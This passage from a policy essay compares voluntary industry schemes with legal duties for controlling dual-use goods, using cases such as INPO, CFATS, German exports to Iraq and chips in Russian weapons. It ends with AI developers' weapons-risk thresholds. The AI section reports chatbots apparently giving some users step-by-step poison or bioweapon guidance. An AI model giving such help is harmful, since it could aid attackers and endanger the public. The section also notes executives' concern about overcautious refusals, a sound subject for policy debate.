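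This conclusion assumes that regulation after a disaster would be excessive. It applies less to the threat of a moderate law, as in Maxwell and colleagues' model. Full liability is also unrealistic for weapons of mass destruction. A small DNA maker could not pay damages for thousands of deaths, and investigators might never trace the material to it.

Engelhardt and Maurer are more hopeful about large buyers. Suppose a big drug company wants strict checks and a small one wants cheap DNA. The big company buys only from sellers that apply the strict standard to all their customers. A seller that relaxes its checks to serve the small company loses the big company's orders and faces a greater risk of liability. In their example, relaxing the checks is unprofitable even if the small company's orders fully replace the lost ones, so the small company has to buy from sellers that check strictly.

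They show only that this can happen, and it requires a big buyer that wants strict checks. Companies with more to gain from the technology often want them because they would lose more from a shutdown, but this holds only under certain conditions. They give Leybold as their dual-use example and say it adopted customer screening because the US government used its purchasing power. They leave out the bad press and the German reforms that Albright's account includes, and they wrongly describe Leybold as a maker of centrifuges.

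The paper is a work in progress, and its treatment of competition among sellers is unfinished. According to the abstract, established sellers may keep newcomers out by proposing a high standard, but according to the main text they would propose a low one, with a proof promised for later. The paper's claims about who benefits from strict rules are therefore weaker than its argument about liability.

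### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry is the success that supporters of self-regulation cite most often. Rees gave the first in-depth account in *Hostages of Each Other*. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police its own "standards of excellence". That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

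The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. At that time 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people, some of them borrowed from other utilities. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant.

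INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them all the grades. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it immediately. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO named only the plants with the top grade.

Poor grades could embarrass executives and also raise their plants' insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged more for poorly rated plants. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its insurance. INPO also met the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

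The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much this connection mattered. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the response of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and sent more inspectors and letters. At least twice, three of the four control room operators were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

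The NRC ordered the plant to close on 31 March 1987. Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan to restart it, but a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of what was then the largest fine in the NRC's history.

INPO had been reporting problems at Peach Bottom for more than two years before the plant closed, although the case is usually cited as proof of INPO's power. Peer pressure alone had not fixed the problems, and only the NRC could order a shutdown. King and Lenox noted that INPO had twice given its assessments to the NRC. Responsible Care, by contrast, had no outside body to enforce its codes.

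INPO also had advantages that few industries share. Its members were few enough to meet in one room. American utilities had traditionally sold power in their own territories at prices approved by regulators, so a careful utility was unlikely to lose customers to a careless one. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* observed that regulated utilities acting together also have less to fear from antitrust law than competing oil companies do.

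The plants did become safer. They had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and one measure of workers' radiation exposure improved sixfold from the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every utility belonged to it and was also regulated by the NRC. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has said that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

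INPO is also a doubtful example of an industry pre-empting regulation, since the NRC continued to license and inspect reactors. The utilities mainly feared that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO is therefore better evidence that an industry body can strengthen legal controls than that it can replace them.

The National Commission thought that oil companies could adapt the nuclear industry's model because the government could make membership a condition of the federal permission they need to drill offshore. It insisted that the American Petroleum Institute should not run the scheme, because a lobby group that had opposed safety rules would lack credibility. Governments could attach the same condition to export licences, but this would not affect a company that sells only unlisted pumps, because it does not need a licence. The bulk DNA trade, with about four large companies,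 resembles the nuclear industry more closely, although its members compete on price.

### Whether stronger threats change behaviour

The best statistical evidence comes from the 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991. It asked companies to cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for missing the targets. According to Maxwell and colleagues, emissions of these chemicals fell by 42 per cent between 1991 and 1994, while emissions of the other chemicals in the same federal database fell by 22 per cent. They suggest that the programme made companies expect regulation of the 17 chemicals.

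Maxwell and colleagues also compared American states from 1987 to 1992, using membership of two conservation groups as a rough measure of how likely regulation was. States with more members per head had lower emissions per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. Because pollution might affect membership, they used membership predicted from factors such as education and voting. The result fits their theory, but it does not prove that companies feared new laws. Companies in states with many environmentalists might also have worried about their neighbours, their employees or lawsuits.

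The EPA eventually invited 10,167 firms to join the 33/50 programme, and about one in eight accepted. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) studied 319 manufacturers with 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. They found that companies joined partly because they expected less scrutiny from inspectors afterwards, and that inspectors did scrutinise them less. Companies in states with more environmentalists were also more likely to join, which gives some support to the idea that firms joined to pre-empt new rules. The wish to attract environmentally minded customers had no detectable effect.

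Innes and Sam concluded that the programme reduced pollution, but researchers disagree about this. An earlier study had found a significant reduction, and a later one argued that the effect disappeared after allowing for trends that affected all companies. Members cut their emissions of the 17 chemicals by 59 per cent between 1990 and 1996, but non-members cut theirs by 43 per cent. Two of the chemicals were also being phased out under an international treaty, though they made up less than 15 per cent of the total.

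These studies give fairly good evidence that pressure from officials makes companies join voluntary programmes, and weaker evidence that the programmes then change what companies do. The pressure also came partly from existing law, because companies that were not inspected would have gained nothing from lighter inspections. This suggests that a voluntary programme for exporters will attract more members where officials already inspect companies and prosecute offenders. But if officials then check members less often, careless exporters have a good reason to join.

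### When the threat fades

A voluntary scheme can weaken the threat of regulation that led to it, because legislators who believe that the industry has dealt with the problem turn to other issues. In the invented example, the pump maker's $3 million programme stops being worthwhile once the managers think the chance of a law is below 30 per cent.

Maxwell and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that companies cannot reverse their voluntary measures. That assumption is reasonable for a factory that has rebuilt its production line, but customer checks depend on staff and habits, which a company can drop within months without outsiders noticing.

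After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the oil industry promised to fund more research on cleaning up spills. The National Commission found that these promises were "soon forgotten as memories dimmed", and that both industry and government were badly unprepared for the 2010 spill.

Companies can also use a voluntary scheme as an argument against a law. When political opposition blocked rules on toxic coal ash from American power stations, the utilities that had opposed the rules relied on a voluntary plan, and the EPA stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. The voluntary plan did not prevent this, though regulation might not have either. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide, the company responsible for the Bhopal plant, gave its membership of Responsible Care as a reason for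 refusing stricter environmental commitments.

A government can make a threat of regulation more durable by saying in advance what will trigger it. In Dawson and Segerson's model, for example, an emissions tax follows if the industry misses its target. This works best when officials can measure the result, which is harder for customer checks than for emissions. Officials could, however, send test enquiries to pump makers and see which ones offer to sell. A law that took effect if too many companies failed this test would give even small exporters a reason to check their customers.

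## What legal duties add and where they fail

A company can leave a voluntary scheme when orders fall, and the threat of a new law fades when politicians lose interest. A law already in force applies whether or not the company is willing, but it works only if officials notice violations and punish them. West Germany had export controls in the 1980s but barely enforced them. The United States let a security law for chemical plants lapse in 2023, and its controls on chip sales to Russia left most of the checking to the sellers.

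### What a law changes

A law binds every company it covers, including those that refused to join a voluntary scheme or joined one to hide poor conduct. It also reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because domestic rivals must pay for the same checks. This is one reason some makers of synthetic DNA want a mandate.

Legal duties can also apply to individuals. When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost, and the manager who approved the sale may have collected a bonus and left. Germany's rule on personal liability puts some of the risk on a senior manager who can stop a doubtful shipment.

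Officials can also demand evidence that a trade association can only ask for. Customs officers can search a company's files and open its crates.

### When an illegal sale stops paying

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

*chance of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the rule*

In a hypothetical case, an illegal sale of pumps would earn $200,000 and the penalty is $5 million. The sale loses money on average if the chance of punishment is above 4 per cent, because 4 per cent of $5 million is $200,000. At 2 per cent, the expected penalty is only $100,000, so the sale is still profitable on average.

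A company is punished for an illegal sale only if officials discover the sale and prosecutors win a penalty. If officials discover one illegal sale in ten and prosecutors win a penalty in 30 per cent of those cases, the chance of punishment is 3 per cent, which is too low to deter the company. Discovering one sale in five would raise the chance to 6 per cent, which would be enough to deter it.

Legislators could instead raise the penalty to $7 million, which costs less than hiring inspectors. But the owners of a small exporter can lose only what the company is worth. If the pump maker is worth $1 million, the chance of punishment has to exceed 20 per cent to deter them. Prison terms for managers avoid this limit.

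Deterrence also depends on how much of the sale a court takes back. If a company makes a $200,000 profit on a $1 million sale and the court takes only the profit, the company breaks even if it is caught and keeps the money if it isn't. If the court takes the full $1 million, a 20 per cent chance of being caught reduces the expected gain to zero, even without a fine.

The condition depends on what managers believe, so a prosecution doesn't deter managers who never hear about it. It also has little bearing on companies that break the rules because they don't understand them.

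### German exports to Iraq

H+H Metalform, a small German company, made flow-forming machines, which shape steel tubes very precisely. The tubes are light and withstand high pressure, so they suit the combustion chambers of missiles such as the Scud. German law already controlled these machines when H+H sold them to Iraq in the 1980s. Rietz (2001), in *German Companies, Deliveries to Areas of Tension*, explained how the sales went ahead anyway. He was the defence lawyer for Dietrich Hinze, one of the company's two owners.

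Iraq's buyers first wanted to make artillery projectiles and did not hide this. They expected the German authorities to refuse machines for larger diameters, so they said that these would make milk and oil separators. A former licensing official, by then a well-paid consultant to exporters, knew that his old colleagues were overworked and knew when a lenient one would be standing in for a strict one. Rietz says the licensing office approved many applications that did not qualify.

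Banks refused to finance an Iraqi order with H+H for nine machines, worth well over $15 million. The Iraqis advanced the money themselves and took a stake in the company. By the time Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, H+H had supplied machinery and components worth nearly $25 million. According to Rietz, the owners had come to depend on Iraqi orders and "closed their eyes to critical questions". A court in Münster sentenced both owners to prison in 1996.

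Few other exporters fared as badly. Rietz reports that the courts dismissed most of the prosecutions and that only a few ended in substantial prison sentences. In a second talk, *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium*, Rietz (2002) blamed this on the weak law of the time. He added that many judges knew little about export law, and that he had used this to negotiate fairly mild sentences in return for guilty pleas.

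Rietz's description of an overstretched office fits the staffing figures he gives, though as a defence lawyer he had reason to spread the blame to officials, and professional secrecy limited what he could disclose. About 85 employees handled around 100,000 applications a year, or roughly five per person every working day. Nobody can check the end use of a missile-grade machine tool at that speed. An exporter who lied was unlikely to be caught, and the penalty was likely to be light if he was.

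### The reforms of 1990 and 1992

Germany tightened its law in 1990 and again in 1992, after deliveries to Iraq and Libya had embarrassed it abroad. The maximum prison term rose to 15 years in some cases, and an exporter could lose the entire proceeds of an illegal sale, a penalty Rietz thought could ruin a small company.

The government also made offenders more likely to be caught. By 2002 the licensing office had four times as many staff and only 25,000 applications a year, so each employee handled about one-sixteenth as many as before. Customs officials audited companies at random. From 1992 the customs investigation service could read suspected exporters' letters and listen to their telephone calls if three judges in Cologne agreed in advance.

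Some courts rejected attempts to exploit the wording of the lists. Anton Eyerle, a manufacturer from Kaufbeuren, had sent missile fuses to Iraq in pieces and argued that the parts were not weapons. The court found that anyone could put them together with a screwdriver, pliers and a soldering iron, and sentenced him to five and a half years. In 1998 a court in Stuttgart imprisoned a man who had sent small centrifuge tubes to Pakistan's enrichment programme. His lawyers argued that the tubes were unfinished because he had left them straight, but the judges replied that the buyer could bend them by hand.

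The reforms' effect on illegal exports is hard to measure. Sales to Iraq would have collapsed anyway because of the United Nations embargo, and the Stuttgart case shows that some Germans were still supplying Pakistan in the 1990s. Rietz says the office refused well under 0.2 per cent of applications, or fewer than 50 a year. He takes this as a sign that companies were checking the rules before they applied, but a lenient office would also have refused few applications. Leybold's strict new system, which dates from the same years, is better evidence that the reforms changed exporters' behaviour.

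The German record is much clearer about the period before the reforms. The legal duty to obtain licences did not stop companies from arming Iraq while the authorities lacked the staff to check what exporters told them.

### Chemical plants without inspectors

The United States has recently moved in the opposite direction, from a legal duty to voluntary help. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. About 45,000 American sites made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Officials classed about 3,200 of them as high-risk. Those sites had to meet 18 security standards, write a security plan and admit inspectors, who could order them to correct faults.

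Congress had to renew the programme periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). But the Senate did not take up the bill before its summer recess, and the law expired on 28 July. Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced* reports that one senator, Rand Paul of Kentucky, blocked the bill. He said the rules favoured big businesses able to afford compliance officers and duplicated the work of other agencies.

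Paul also argued that companies had managed security before the government got involved. ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) quotes him saying in a speech that they "had to insure things". Insurance gives the owner of an expensive plant a reason to protect it, but much less reason to worry about the theft of a few drums of a chemical. Losing them would cost the plant little, even though they could supply a bomb-maker.

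Murray, who ran chemical security at CISA, the agency in charge of the programme, gave inspection figures in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023), four months after the lapse. Her staff had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third had found a security gap. At those rates, inspectors would have made about 6,200 visits between the lapse and the end of October 2026 and found gaps on more than 2,000 of them. The number of gaps is more worrying because the sites had known that inspectors would come.

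CISA had also been checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist. Murray estimated that in four months companies had decided whether to admit some 36,000 employees without this check, and that one of them was probably on the list. Her estimate is reasonable, because the vetting programme had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or about one in every 38,000. But being on the list is not proof of a plot, and Murray was openly campaigning to get the programme back.

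After the lapse, companies could still use ChemLock, a free service that offered advice, training and security assessments to any site that asked. Murray said it was "in no way a replacement for CFATS". A site with poor security did not have to ask for help, and officials could no longer require companies to report which chemicals they held. Murray estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals in the first four months.

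The voluntary service then shrank as well. GAO found that the number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. CISA also cut most of ChemLock's on-site assessments. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call and that they missed being able to discuss weaknesses frankly with experienced officials. Voluntary help, like inspection, depends on public money, and an agency with no legal duty to inspect can quietly cut that help.

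Many companies wanted the legal programme back. Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* reported that industry leaders renewed their calls for it early in 2024. They wanted it because companies cannot search the government's watchlist. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to submit names voluntarily. The department rejected the idea, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns, although the old vetting programme had cost only about $500,000 a year. In November 2026 CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported that Congress had still not revived CFATS.

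The lapse could have been an unusually good test of whether companies keep up their precautions when a legal duty ends, but CISA has never assessed its effects, and GAO found that the agency no longer kept the old inspection data in a reliable form. The record therefore shows what officials can no longer see or enforce, but not how many sites now have weaker security.

CFATS had also been a weak law for years. The Washington Times (2012) reported a congressman's complaint that, by the end of 2011, officials had approved none of more than 4,000 security plans. A later GAO review found that officials had not updated their guidance to sites, including advice on cybersecurity, for more than ten years.

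### Western chips in Russian weapons

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies severely restricted exports of computer chips to Russia, but investigators kept finding Western chips in Russian weapons. In August 2022, RUSI, a British research institute, documented 450 foreign components in Russian equipment, 318 of them American.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) examined four large American manufacturers (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments) whose chips were often found in Russian weapons. The companies sold many of their chips through distributors, whose customers could resell them to Russia through places such as Hong Kong, mainland China and Turkey. The law prohibited those resales, but it let each manufacturer decide how closely to watch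 its distributors.

Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield averaged $1.04 billion a month before the restrictions. Imports fell by 45 per cent in the first six months, to $565 million a month, and then recovered. From January to October 2023 they averaged $932 million a month, only 10 per cent below the old level. Because these figures measure value and smugglers charge more, the quantity of goods may have fallen further. Even so, the controls worked best before Russia's buyers had found new routes.

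None of the four companies audited all its distributors every year. All except AMD were slow to respond when outside investigators traced their chips to Russian weapons. The subcommittee's staff compared the chip makers with banks, which have to look for money laundering. After the Kyiv researchers published a report on the trade in June 2023, banks contacted them to ask how to spot suspicious deals, but no chip maker did.

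The report, by staff of the subcommittee's Democratic majority, is harshly worded. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, went further at a hearing that September. Defense One's *The big loophole allowing Russia to access US chips?* (2024) quotes him as saying that manufacturers were "objectively and consciously failing" to keep their technology from Russia. There is stronger evidence that manufacturers were slow to act than that they failed on purpose. Chips are small and cheap and pass through many intermediaries, and Russia imported $8.8 billion worth of the most sensitive goods in ten months of 2023, in more than 800,000 transactions.

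But the companies could have done more. All four identified and blocked suspicious sales in 2024, after the inquiry had begun, and the staff concluded that better checks would have caught these sales sooner. They also found that some companies were doing only what the law required. If so, the law was part of the problem, since a manufacturer could comply and still know very little about where its chips went.

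In December 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a second report, on the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls. The subcommittee found that the department's export-control bureau lacked the resources to enforce them and relied too heavily on chip makers to comply voluntarily (Fortune, 2024). Blumenthal (2024) urged the Commerce Secretary to use all of the bureau's existing powers, but accepted that Congress had to give the bureau more money. The incoming Trump administration was then promising to cut the size of the federal government.

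The chip case therefore combines a legal prohibition with largely discretionary checks. The prohibition let officials punish a company that knowingly sold to Russia, but gave companies much less reason to find out what their distributors' customers were doing.

### A $140 million penalty

The case against Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that sells chip-design tools, is an example of successful American enforcement. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. According to the US Justice Department, it had sold its tools to China's National University of Defense Technology. The United States had restricted sales to the university in 2015 because officials believed its supercomputers supported the simulation of nuclear explosions. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary used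 another name for the university.

The sales were worth roughly $45 million. If all of that was gain, the penalty made them an expected loss only if the chance of punishment was above about 32 per cent. If half was gain, the threshold was 16 per cent. Even a penalty three times the value of the sales therefore deters only a company that expects to be caught fairly often.

The punishment also came about ten years after the first illegal sales, and managers tend to give less weight to distant costs. In the invented pump example, a company that discounts future costs by 8 per cent a year would count a $5 million penalty seven years away as about $2.9 million today. The chance of punishment would then have to be nearly 7 per cent, instead of 4, to deter the sale.

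### Proving what an exporter knew

Catch-all controls depend on what the exporter knew, which Rietz considered their main weakness. Prosecutors often struggle to prove that a company knew the real purpose of a sale, because the buyer has disguised it. A company that asks no questions may therefore be safer from prosecution than one that asks and keeps a record of a worrying answer. Rietz still wanted more catch-all controls and shorter lists, because buyers can always find an unlisted substitute.

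One response is to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which American law already does. Prosecutors then have to prove that the company avoided an obvious question, which can also be hard. Officials can also inform companies directly. The US Commerce Department sends exporters letters naming customers that may be diverting goods, and a company that has received one can hardly claim it had no reason to check. Rietz cautioned that German warnings of this kind often arrived late or left out the names of suspect companies. Buyers also learned of the warnings and changed their names.

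European dual-use law does not oblige a pump maker that receives a suspicious enquiry to report it, so the company can simply delete the email. A duty to report would address this directly. European rules on chemicals that can be made into home-made explosives already require sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, including attempts they refused. The same rule for dual-use goods would let officials warn other manufacturers before the buyer reached them.

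Such a duty is hard to enforce against a single company, since officials cannot see an email that it has deleted. But buyers usually approach several manufacturers, so if three pump makers report a trading company and two others that it contacted do not, inspectors know whose files to read. The greater danger is that companies will report every unfamiliar customer to protect themselves, which would make the useful reports hard to find. Officials can reduce this by publishing clear examples and telling companies which of their reports helped. Olson and colleagues found that the American government rarely gave such feedback.

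### Leniency for companies that report themselves

Officials will never have enough staff to find every illegal sale, so they also offer lighter penalties to companies that report their own. The Justice Department did this in the case of MilliporeSigma, an American supplier of laboratory chemicals and biological materials. A salesman there had helped a customer buy products under the pretense that they were for a university laboratory, and the customer shipped them to China with false export papers. The company found the suspicious orders and promptly reported them. In May 2024 the department announced that both men had pleaded guilty and that it would not prosecute the company. Cadence, which did not report itself, received credit only for cooperating later.

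Leniency works less well when there are few inspections. Suppose the pump maker discovers that a salesman has made the illegal $200,000 sale. If it reports him, it must give up the $200,000 but pays no fine. If it keeps quiet and has a 3 per cent chance of a $5 million penalty, its expected cost is $150,000, less than it would lose by reporting. At 6 per cent, the expected cost of silence is $300,000, so reporting is cheaper. The threshold is 4 per cent, the same as for deterring the sale.

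The government could lower that threshold by letting the company keep some of the profit, but then a company could sell illegally, confess and still make money. Personal liability is a better way to encourage reports, because a manager who did nothing wrong may not want to risk prison to protect a salesman. In the University of Georgia survey, more than half of leading American exporters had reported their own violations, so the incentive evidently works for some large companies. It would not have led H+H to report, because its owners had arranged the sales themselves.

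### Foreign sellers

German exporters used to avoid strict rules by shipping through subsidiaries in countries such as France, Britain or Portugal. Rietz thought the European Union's common rules of 2000 had made this harder. Critics of the German reforms complained that companies in other NATO countries were taking the contracts German firms had to refuse. In those cases, Germany lost the business and the buyer still got the goods.

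The United States has extended its export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. It applied this rule to Russia and Belarus in 2022, and by August 2024 it had also restricted sales to more than 1,000 companies and other bodies that it linked to Russia's military. But a trader in Hong Kong can evade these restrictions by setting up a new company faster than officials can list the old one. Manufacturers can make evasion harder by requiring distributors to report who bought each batch and cutting off those that refuse.

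A country's control over foreign buyers depends mainly on whether they can get the product elsewhere. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Russia had few ready substitutes for American chips, which gave the United States a better chance of restricting supply than it would have with ordinary vacuum pumps. When many countries make a product, a law in one achieves little unless most of the others adopt it.

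### Compliance on paper

A legal duty can lead companies to do only what an inspector will check. Rietz counted more than 1,200 entries on the German export list and found the law difficult even for experienced lawyers. He feared that some small companies were ignoring the rules because they could not understand them, while others gave up exporting altogether. Paul's complaint that CFATS favoured companies with compliance officers is somewhat persuasive for the same reason.

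CFATS tried to avoid box-ticking by setting the security a site had to achieve and letting the company choose how to achieve it, so a small warehouse did not need the same equipment as a refinery. Inspectors then visited to check whether the company's plan worked, and a site with a good plan on file could still fail. They found, for example, intrusion alarms that nobody was monitoring. This kind of rule depends heavily on skilled inspectors, and CISA told GAO that the people who left in 2025 included veterans with expertise in chemical security.

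## AI developers' own limits on weapons-relevant help

AI developers themselves do much of the work that officials and auditors do in the chemical industry. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each decide when a model is too capable of giving material help towards a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. They test their own models for this capability, choose the safeguards, and approve the customers who get fuller access. Some laws now require large developers to publish procedures of this kind, but the companies write most of the content.

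An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can also monitor how customers use it and close an account halfway through a project, although it cannot take back answers already given. Exporters lack this kind of control; a pump maker, for example, usually loses track of a pump once it leaves the factory.

### From a threshold to a vetted user

A developer first decides how much help would be dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main set of safety rules, sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what that person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can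 produce a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

Anthropic uses similar thresholds. In the system card for its Mythos 5.1 model, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic describes CB-1 as the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

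OpenAI compares each model with a fixed 2021 baseline, so a model's help counts even if a competitor already offers it. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the chatbots already on sale, every developer could excuse a dangerous product by pointing to someone else's.

OpenAI has no such threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons. In 2025 it moved them to a list of subjects for further research, reasoning that much of the necessary expertise is secret and that a bomb-maker would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about these weapons, but it relies on secrecy laws and export controls for much of the protection against them. Its voluntary limits are therefore weakest in the area that the law controls most strictly.

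The developer then tests the model. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests, on its most powerful settings, to find out what a determined user might eventually get from it. It runs automated tests first and decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. If the result is unclear, it can turn to outside experts or laboratory studies. It treats any result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

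OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reads the results and recommends what to do. Unlike Leybold's export control office, the group has no veto, so the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

If a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. The company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations with software and human reviewers, or limit access to people it trusts. For each safeguard, OpenAI is supposed to choose how to measure how well it works and set a minimum result.

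Anthropic used several of these methods when it released one model in two forms in June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only vetted users could use Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Fable 5 passed many biology questions to an older, weaker model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called Fable 5 the best model available but thought the range of questions it passed on was "sometimes comically" broad.

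Vetting lets a vaccine laboratory ask questions that a filter would block for everyone else. It also gives Anthropic a problem that exporters have long had with end users. Anthropic can check that a laboratory exists and does genuine research, but it cannot be sure what each employee wants the answers for.

### Ratings based on suspicion

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks with other software. The company treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Three months earlier, OpenAI had written that its models were safe in such areas because they were not yet capable enough to be a severe danger, but from the release of ChatGPT agent onward it relied on its safeguards.

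This resembles the rule in Flanders that an exporter needs a licence once it has grounds for suspicion. No law required OpenAI to do the same, and a lower rating would have spared it the work. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the company for acting before it had proof and for having outsiders test the product. OpenAI gave GPT-5, its next main model, the same precautionary rating.

A company that raises a model's risk rating on suspicion can later lower it. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers. Hundreds of users had reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow.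 Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals hindered health researchers.

The account has limits. Pearl (2026) explains in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that it comes from current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the questions were about poisons. Making a working weapon also takes much more than instructions a student can follow, and researchers still disagree about how much chatbots add to what people can find elsewhere. The executives' concern was also reasonable, since a model that refuses to discuss viruses is of little use to a doctor.

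OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. It acted much like the pump maker who deletes a suspicious email. Someone whose account OpenAI closes can open one with another developer the same day, and that developer will not know about the earlier questions.

Anthropic's recent ratings raise a different difficulty, which concerns the higher threshold, CB-2. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had money and skill. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same rating in July. It later gave Mythos 5.1 that rating too, again with some uncertainty.

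OpenAI was unsure whether its models had reached its High threshold and treated them as though they had, while Anthropic was unsure about its CB-2 threshold and treated its models as though they had not reached it. Anthropic's judgement may well be correct, since a model can help skilled attackers without being able to replace a rare expert. But when the evidence is close, the decision depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. At both companies, the people who set the threshold and interpret the tests work for the business that wants to sell the model.

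### How well companies keep their promises

Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments drawn up with the White House, including one to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring guide for the commitments and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

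OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score for this was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. This is a serious weakness in the limits on weapons-relevant help, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or checks on users.

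Wang and colleagues could score companies only on public information, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also have scored zero. The low scores therefore reflect secrecy as well as neglect. Companies have good reason to hide the details of their defences from thieves, but much less reason to hide whether an outside auditor has ever examined those defences. The study's main recommendation was that companies publish evidence that others can verify.

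The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a broader scorecard, the *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five other developers, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, received a D or D-minus. The grades cover many subjects besides weapons, and the institute is hardly neutral. Still, the gap between the top three and the rest matters if people refused help by one developer can get it from a less strict one.

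*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists features that AI developers' written policies share. These include plans for when to test models, arrangements for oversight, and conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. As with DNA screening, outsiders can hardly tell how carefully each company follows its own policy.

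Some promises are so loosely worded that a company could hardly break them. OpenAI promises to have outsiders evaluate a model's dangerous abilities if it decides the launch warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". A scorecard can record whether these tests took place, but skipping them would not show that the company broke its word.

Even basic facts about who does the work can be disputed. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company denied this and said the team remained. Readers cannot settle the question from the published framework, which describes the Safety Advisory Group's role but does not say how many people test the models. An inspector with a legal right to enter could settle it quickly by asking to see the staff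 list.

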